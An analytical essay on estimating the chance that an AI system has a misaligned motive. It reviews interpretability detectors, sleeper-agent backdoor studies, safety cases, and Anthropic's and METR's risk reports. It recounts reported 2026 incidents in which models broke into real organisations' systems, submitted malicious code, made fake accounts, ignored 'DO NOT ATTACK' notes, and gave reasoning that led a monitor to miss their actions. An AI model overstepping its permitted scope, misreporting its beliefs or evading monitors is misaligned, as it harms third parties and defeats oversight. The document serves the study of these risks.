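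Suppose an internal detector flags 80 per cent of misaligned systems, even among those that recognise every test, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. With even prior odds and w at 10 per cent, it lowers the chance of misalignment from the 9 per cent that remained after behavioural testing to about 2 per cent, which more behavioural tests could not do. A second detector would help less, because the two would probably share blind spots.

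The best results so far come from models in which researchers deliberately planted bad behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers examined "sleeper agents", which they had trained to misbehave on a particular cue, such as a date. A simple detector predicted almost perfectly from the models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the detector's success might be a side effect of how they had planted the behaviour.

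Interpretability can also make behavioural tests more informative. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity that represented awareness of testing in Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which at least shows that this awareness was affecting the results. A developer who could reliably suppress it would reduce w directly.

Results from an actual incident were much weaker. Anthropic applied two tools to the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package while writing that the internet was simulated. One tool detected internal activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences. The other tool, which translates internal activity into ordinary prose, described a real environment for 44 of the 234 actions where the model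 referred to a simulation.

These figures suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the translation tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. Anthropic also found that 4 per cent of the model's reassuring answers to questions carried internal signs of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". The company points out that such signs may only describe the text, since the model was writing a justification for continuing.

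Kovařík and colleagues add that a capable system may learn that researchers examine its internals and act to make the examination less informative. Even without any such plan by the system, developers who penalise whatever a detector flags may train a system that the detector can't read. Interpretability may still be harder to fool than a standard test, so evidence from it deserves some weight. But any figure like the 80 per cent above is a guess, because nobody has yet shown that a detector works on a motive that arose naturally.

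### What the 2026 incidents revealed

Tests are better at finding evidence against a model than at ruling out a misaligned motive. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) write that they know of no evaluation that can guarantee that a model tends to behave as intended. They recommend that government agencies run something like a background check, looking for signs of sabotage, lying, deliberate underperformance and similar conduct. In the summer of 2026, plenty of evidence emerged against several models, but their motives were still hard to determine.

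In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in which they had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that the internet was part of the simulation. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on their own statements.

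In the most telling experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the outputs that the model had seen during the incident, one output at a time. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but almost never did so during the task.

The edited transcript mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic replayed it from just before the model committed to the malicious package, the added evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If an honest mistake about the simulation had caused the attack, correcting that mistake should have lowered the second share.

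However, the model's beliefs did have some effect. When one line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the model had taken three turns in between.

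The other models reacted to different things. Claude Opus 4.7 had realised it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise permitted this. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut its activity against the target from about 69 to 23 per cent of replays, and a direct instruction from the operator ended it. An unnamed research model had attacked neighbouring systems on the network after its own target shut down. In replays where it could end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing the target.

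A strong drive to finish the task explains these results well, and much better than a hidden long-term aim does. A system with such an aim would have little reason to care whether it could quit without penalty, and good reason not to attack real companies in runs its developer records. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal anything. But the absence of such signs is only slight evidence against scheming, because a careful schemer would avoid revealing its aim in an exercise like this.

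It would still be a mistake to conclude that the models had no misaligned motive. A drive to finish the task is misaligned if it leads a system to act against its instructions, and Mythos 5 acted against its instructions in tests by Järviniemi and colleagues. They were investigating a separate incident at AISI in July, in which the model had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The AISI researchers also replayed the attack after adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes on its earlier work, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The evidence that Mythos 5 had a misaligned motive in the broad sense is therefore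 strong, but the evidence for scheming has hardly changed.

Asking Mythos 5 about its conduct was a poor way to predict it. When its notes contained enough evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with the same notes, it attacked in every replay. Five other models also often acted against their own answers. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27 per cent of the time) than when asked normally (13 per cent).

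Mythos 5's written reasoning also made its actions harder for one of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, to catch. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the reasoning, compared with about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. A developer who treats a model's explanation as independent evidence of good intentions could make the same error.

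Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught it to accept failure and respect limits, and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

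The rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the situation. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, while 9 in 43 is about 1 in 5. The first figure covers many models and many runs that never reached the internet, so the two aren't directly comparable, but no single rate like Kovařík and colleagues' 1 per cent could describe both. Results from simulations also varied. In Anthropic's version of the exercise, which used an AI auditor to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 33 per cent of runs. In AISI's version, it delivered malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs. The two teams counted different acts, and a developer choosing a likelihood would have to decide which exercise was closer to the work it planned to delegate.

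Models can produce the same clean result for different reasons. In AISI's exercises, neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever delivered malicious code to an outsider. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, but the model may have recognized that its alignment was being tested. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, and the model might go ahead if those obstacles were removed.

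## How errors in the argument limit small probabilities

Each calculation in the last section assumed something about how a misaligned system behaves, such as how often it defects or whether it can recognise a test. If the assumption is wrong, the result is wrong too, however many tests the developer ran. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. They point out that a report putting the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability of the catastrophe X is

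P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument yields one in a billion, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and leaves a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so even an argument that gave a figure of one in a trillion would barely change the total. In their example, Ord and colleagues assume a risk of only 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of about one in a million.

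The correction hardly changes large probabilities. With the same chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10 per cent stays at about 10 per cent. An error could also mean that the report overstates the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by much more.

### How often arguments are wrong

An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. Before the 1945 Trinity test, physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction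 that supplied most of the energy.

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use rough substitutes. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is probably a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though these were mostly rounding and copying errors.

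An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance that the collider would produce matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

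Using several independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes, each covering the case in which the previous one was wrong. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Three such arguments could not support a figure anywhere near that small.

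Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They argue that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that people can estimate small probabilities when they understand the process well, as lottery operators do. Neither point does much to justify assigning a very small probability to AI misalignment, because there is a plausible mechanism for harm and nobody understands training as well as they understand a lottery.

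### What this does to a safety case

A safety case for delegation might conclude that an AI system has no misaligned motive. If the argument is flawed, the developer must rely on the remaining evidence, which may support an estimate little better than the prior. The table shows how unlikely a flaw must be for the developer to stay within each of two limits, even if a sound argument would rule out the motive completely. The limits come from the earlier examples of the company that lets an AI direct its work and the regulator that allows one catastrophe per million years of operation.

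| Probability of a misaligned motive if the argument is flawed | Largest chance of a flaw, limit of 1 in 8,550 | Largest chance of a flaw, limit of 1 in 430,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 107,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 86 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 430 |

In the top row, the argument would have to be more reliable than a typical scientific paper to meet even the looser limit. Safety cases for AI are a new kind of document, and there is no reason to expect them to be more reliable than published science. In the bottom row, an argument with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong would meet the looser limit. So someone who shares Carlsmith's prior for scheming and someone who shares Belrose and Pope's should also disagree by a factor of 250 about how reliable the safety case has to be.

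The top row may still be too optimistic if the AI helped to produce the argument. Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside, which is reasonable for colliders. Suppose an aligned system's safety case has a hidden flaw 1 per cent of the time, while a misaligned system manages to plant one half the time. With a 25 per cent prior, the probability of a misaligned motive given a flawed argument is

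(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 94%

The developer would be relying on the argument in just the cases where the argument was least likely to be sound.

### Measuring confidence

A similar problem arises with safety cases. A safety case usually ends in a flat claim, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and a decision-maker needs to know how confident to be in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is wrong one time in 20. The claim is that it will be sunny, and the confidence in the claim is 95 per cent. A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim, for example that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is below 1 per cent rather than zero.

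They took a fragment of a safety case which argued that a model lacked the ability to help cybercriminals, and calculated how confident its author would have to be in each component. The fragment had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, the author would have to be 99.3 per cent confident in every component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Equivalently, seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to about 5 per cent.

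Confidence of 95 per cent in the argument is not much for this purpose. If a flawed argument leaves a 25 per cent chance of a misaligned motive, a 5 per cent chance of a flaw adds 1.25 per cent, or 1 in 80, to the overall chance. Reducing the total doubt to 1 in 8,550 would mean reducing the doubt about each of the seven components to about 1 in 60,000. Barrett and colleagues suspect that even 99.3 per cent confidence would be very hard to achieve for a component that depends on a judgement about the future, and a full safety case has far more than seven components.

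This limit is less severe if several independent arguments support the same claim, because they would all have to fail for the claim to lose its support. But a shared weakness would remove much of this benefit, and many arguments about AI motives probably share the assumption that the system isn't shaping the evidence.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models as a simulated expert panel to estimate the doubts, so that outsiders could reproduce the figures. This makes the process more transparent, but a panel can still make the same mistake every time.

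### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances and of how people oversee it. Tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, so the argument didn't depend on whether its motives were misaligned.

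Six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about a day a week for three months on the case. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises it as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, but they didn't think the argument worked. The case never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They then looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. An AI system that could make one bad change through a trusted channel might do as much damage without hiding anything for long.

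Their other main example is weaker. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes, a serious loss but below their own threshold. Still, one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that severe harm always requires stealth.

The reviewers used the logic of Bayes' rule to weigh the test results. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They declined to publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. In any case, the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

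DeepMind listed several doubts about its own case but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risk acceptable. But DeepMind did not estimate that risk, explain why it was acceptable, or set a numerical target to compare it with. The reviewers held that nobody can accept a remaining risk while doubts that could defeat the argument are unresolved.

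The reviewers therefore never assessed confidence in the conclusion, which they considered mainly useful once an argument is logically sound and someone has dealt with the doubts about it. Because they had concluded that the argument was flawed, only the second term of the formula was left. That term may still have been small, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was a limited model by today's standards, but the safety case gave no way to estimate it. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it deployed the model or meant it as research.

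### A robotics firm's allowance for scheming

Some of the same people then tried to write a safety case with a number in it, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people in places such as car factories. Four team members played the safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks.

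The case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divided this total among the possible causes:

| Cause of the harm | Allowance over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
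| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 |

Aviation regulators divide their overall allowance among possible failures in much the same way, but they started from an accident rate. RobotCorp's total has no comparable basis. The team's own list of problems includes "No derivation of the numeric target", and the member who examined the decision recorded that they understood the derivation "not at all" and that the decision depended on it. The team divided the total by halving it and then halving one of the halves, without evidence that scheming and mistakes are equally likely to cause harm.

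The case may also count the allowance for scheming twice. A scheming agent could sabotage the robots' code or act directly on the company's systems, for instance by diverting money to buy computing power. The case sets the limit for sabotaged code at 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance, and the amount to reserve for direct action is still undecided.

The argument could not have supported the figure of 1 in 40,000 anyway, as the team largely acknowledges. It began with DeepMind's claim that the model lacks the ability to scheme, but the team now expects to drop that claim. The remaining safeguards are checks on the code before it enters the product and physical limits on the robots, which software can't override. Because the case assumes that the agent is misaligned, these safeguards have to justify the whole figure on their own.

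In a hypothetical case where the agent makes one serious attempt in three months and the physical limits stop 99 per cent of the harmful code that gets past the checks, the checks may miss at most 1 attack in 400. Under the 3/n rule, the company could show this by planting about 1,200 realistic attacks and catching them all. If the agent makes ten attempts, the checks may miss at most 1 in 4,000, and the company would have to plant and catch about 12,000. This is expensive but possible, and much easier than showing that the agent's chance of having a misaligned motive is 1 in 40,000. RobotCorp had gathered none of this evidence, and the team found no established practice for calibrating one of its checks, which looks for attacks spread over several code changes.

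Even if the tests were complete, the argument could still be wrong. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 100, and the chance of harm given a flaw were also 1 in 100, this alone would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from scheming. That would use up the total risk allowed from all causes.

The team responded sensibly to these gaps by asking whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence instead of whether to deploy the agent. It also decided to disregard anything the agent wrote about its own code unless someone confirmed it independently. It is fair to criticize the draft for omitting the derivation. The draft was written to try out a method, but a real company could easily publish a number with as little support.

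### Whether such probabilities mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a probability should inform policy only if it has a proper basis, such as an insurer's count of past accidents or a physicist's calculation from a well-tested theory. Forecasters estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction have no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so they can rely only on their own judgement. The same is largely true of estimates of the chance that a particular system has a misaligned motive.

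A good forecasting record doesn't solve this, because common scoring rules hardly penalise errors about rare events. The Brier score, for example, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance loses 0.0001 points and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance loses almost nothing, so their scores are nearly the same.

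Forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Individuals differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent and another who considers it effectively zero.

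In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning more might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, so the sizes of the two groups are uncertain.

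Recent events give some reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had come closer. Someone who expects slow progress will naturally see less danger this century. But the forecasts were about things like revenue and test results, and predicting those well doesn't show that someone can judge a system's motives.

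The usual reply is that refusing to give a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against its fatal 1986 launch although they had no large statistical trials to draw on, and NASA still had to launch or wait. The paper argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough probabilities, because doing nothing also has consequences. Under the break-even rule, a company that delegates a decision when the possible loss is 999 times the gain is acting as if the chance of loss were below 0.1 per cent, whether or not it states that figure.

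This reply is right that the company's decision implies an upper limit on the probability, but it doesn't show that the company has a good way of telling whether the true figure is below that limit. It also doesn't justify making up a number, since almost any alarming claim can look important if someone gives it a 1 per cent chance without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are useful across a wide range of risk estimates. That is a good answer for a government that can choose such policies, but it helps less when a company has to decide whether to hand its safety research to an AI, because that decision depends on the estimate.

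### Using ranges

A compromise is to state a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sorts likelihoods into bands spanning orders of magnitude. The paper's own method asks experts for a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. A range is more honest than a single figure, and it is sometimes enough to make a decision. If every reasonable estimate of the chance of a misaligned motive is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a limit of 1 in 8,550 rules out delegation, whatever the exact figure.

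Often, though, the range will include the limit. Suppose a developer thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The middle of that range is about 1 in 3,000, but the average, which is what matters for a single decision, is about 1 in 360. Nearly all of that average comes from the most pessimistic estimate. This is the argument-error formula with four possible arguments instead of two. Lowering the most optimistic estimate would barely change the average, so a developer who wants a low overall probability has to find a reason to discard the most pessimistic one.

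### What experts can estimate about motives

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting such judgements without letting one confident person dominate. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, experts estimate ranges separately, discuss their reasons, and then revise their ranges separately. A computer simulation draws repeatedly from everyone's ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm.

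The method suits cybercrime because the problem divides into familiar parts: how many criminals attempt an attack, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage results. Experts start with the rates from before criminals had AI, then estimate how those rates would change if criminals had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. In one check, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three. The check involved only one expert, but it shows that the field has enough shared knowledge for someone to recognise a bad estimate.

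The same check seems unlikely to work for motives. Scheming by AI has no earlier rate to start from, because it didn't exist before AI. Benchmarks measure ability instead of aims, and a model might deliberately underperform on them, which would make every estimate based on them too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of missing a model's true abilities, for this or other reasons, to outweigh every other quantity in the calculation. They have tested their method in depth only on cybercrime, although they believe it can extend to loss of control.

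Experts can say more about the later steps from motive to harm. They can use experience with fraud, espionage and staged attacks to estimate how likely a system with a misaligned motive would be to find an opportunity to act on it, and how likely reviewers would be to catch the system. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), for example, asked experts to compare the chance of a harmful human decision when people have access to a scheming AI with the chance when the AI isn't scheming. A developer can use such answers to judge how much damage a misaligned motive could do, but not how likely the motive is, because the experts were asked to assume it.

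For the motive itself, elicitation is most useful for locating disagreements. A panel could give separate estimates of the prior, of the chance that a misaligned system would recognise every test, and of the chance that an interpretability tool would miss it. If the experts disagreed only about the second, the developer would know to direct its research there. Researchers could also give the experts practice questions about models with planted motives, since the right answers are known. An expert who consistently misjudged whether auditors would find a planted motive would deserve less weight, though a good score wouldn't show that the expert could judge motives that arose naturally. Huang and colleagues faced a similar limit when testing their own predictions, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control.

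## What AI developers and regulators state in place of a number

RobotCorp's team had to invent a limit for scheming because no real developer has published one that it could borrow. Developers describe the risk in words instead. Anthropic has done so repeatedly since October 2025, and its ratings of misalignment risk have changed like this:

| Published | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
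| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

### The arguments behind Anthropic's ratings

The first rating came from a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They relied on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. They were only "moderately confident" about its goals and its inability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. They chose not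 to call the document a safety case because that might imply that Anthropic had met a risk level it had set in advance.

By February 2026, Anthropic's argument had four parts. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, that alignment tests had found no such goals, that the model could not have undermined those tests, and that it had limited ability to reason in secret or complete long tasks. The third claim supports the second, because clean test results are weak evidence if the model could have faked them.

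The February report gives a number for the severity of sabotage. Anthropic said it was concentrating on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more. An increase of half would add 5 percentage points if the likelihood started at 10 per cent, but 0.05 points if it started at 0.1 per cent.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assessed how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic considered this its best-aligned model so far but put the risk higher than before, because the model was much more capable and staff let it work with less supervision. The jump in ability also weakened the argument from earlier models, the first of February's four claims. Anthropic had also found mistakes in its own training, monitoring, evaluation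 and security, and said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

The April update said Anthropic would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. Another version describes only an achievable path to "significant improvement" on the failures already identified in Mythos Preview. Both versions kept the rating at "very low" although the risk had gone up. The risk can evidently rise without changing the rating, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

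The August *Risk Report* (2026) is the most formal of the series. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplied the probability that it exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But it estimated these terms in words rather than numbers. Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that appears across many situations is "very unlikely". If it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm. The expected harm from misalignment that the company already knows about is "low". Multiplying is the right way to combine such terms, but a second person can't check the result when the terms are words.

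The ratings don't appear to correspond to fixed probabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), did not think "very low", "low" or "medium" had strict definitions, so he called the conclusion "kind of vibey".

Some of the inputs do have numbers. Two AI monitors checked samples of the work that models did inside Anthropic. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor read all the responses from the most common agent software where the model had reasoned at length, but only 5 per cent of other such responses that involved tools. The second read as little as 0.2 per cent of some tool use. If a model committed ten harmful acts, a 5 per cent sample would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, and a 0.2 per cent sample about a 2 per cent chance. The monitor would still have to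 recognise the act as harmful. Anthropic's claim that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm therefore depends heavily on where a misbehaving model acts and how often.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised the rating mainly because Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during testing at AISI, though Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", so the higher rating was a precaution.

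That is a sensible response to the problem that Ord and colleagues described, though it may look inconsistent. The arguments yielded one estimate, and the incident gave Anthropic a reason to doubt them. Mowshowitz agreed that this kind of uncertainty alone justified "low", and would have leaned towards "medium".

He also noticed that the overall rating could not have been "very low" even without the incident, if the words mean the same thing throughout the document. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants in a model, as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

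### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed most of these assessments, and it has usually endorsed the conclusion but criticized the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that a model might be able to act on a bad intention without writing it out, so Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

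Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less able, since unreliable models get fewer responsibilities and so fewer chances for sabotage. METR also disputed this, replying that a model might prefer to mislead researchers about the trend in AI abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

Anthropic fixed some of the problems that the review found in the argument. This is partly why the review's final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft.

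METR agreed more conditionally about Opus 4.6. It accepted the description "very low but not negligible" but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most about the alignment tests, because the model might have recognised them and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found in other ways, so they might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

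Those weeks may be only weak evidence about motive. If a model with a dangerous motive had a 20 per cent chance of causing a visible incident in that time, and an aligned model had none, a quiet start would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8. That would lower a 1 per cent probability of a dangerous motive to about 0.8 per cent. A schemer waiting for a better opportunity would always have a quiet start, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability would not change. The weeks are better evidence about ability, because millions of users would probably discover a dramatic new skill quickly. But Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

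The absence of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Nobody noticed until August. METR was referring to public use, so this doesn't contradict its statement, but METR would presumably have wanted to know. Anthropic afterwards searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is much stronger evidence than a few weeks without a known incident.

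In August, Anthropic also raised its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It had discovered that it ran about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without the usual filters for biological weapons, so the risk in February had been higher than it believed at the time. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

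METR was harshest about a different section of the February report, which rated the risk from AI that automates research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One of its objections was that Anthropic had put too much weight on a survey of 16 employees.

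Anthropic and METR disagreed more sharply over the August report. Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research is met when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to help. Anthropic treats this as an early warning, and believed that its models had not reached it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In a November 2026 review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The two organisations could tell that they disagreed about the threshold because it specifies a doubling, but they could not tell from the word "low" whether they agreed on the size of the risk.

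Reviewers' independence has varied. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the review of automated research two weeks later, METR had extensive access to unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

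### Added risk and industry-wide risk

A rating of "very low" doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. In February, Anthropic said that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the company's continued existence let it do three kinds of useful things: provide beneficial uses of AI, develop safety practices that other developers could copy, and inform the public about AI.

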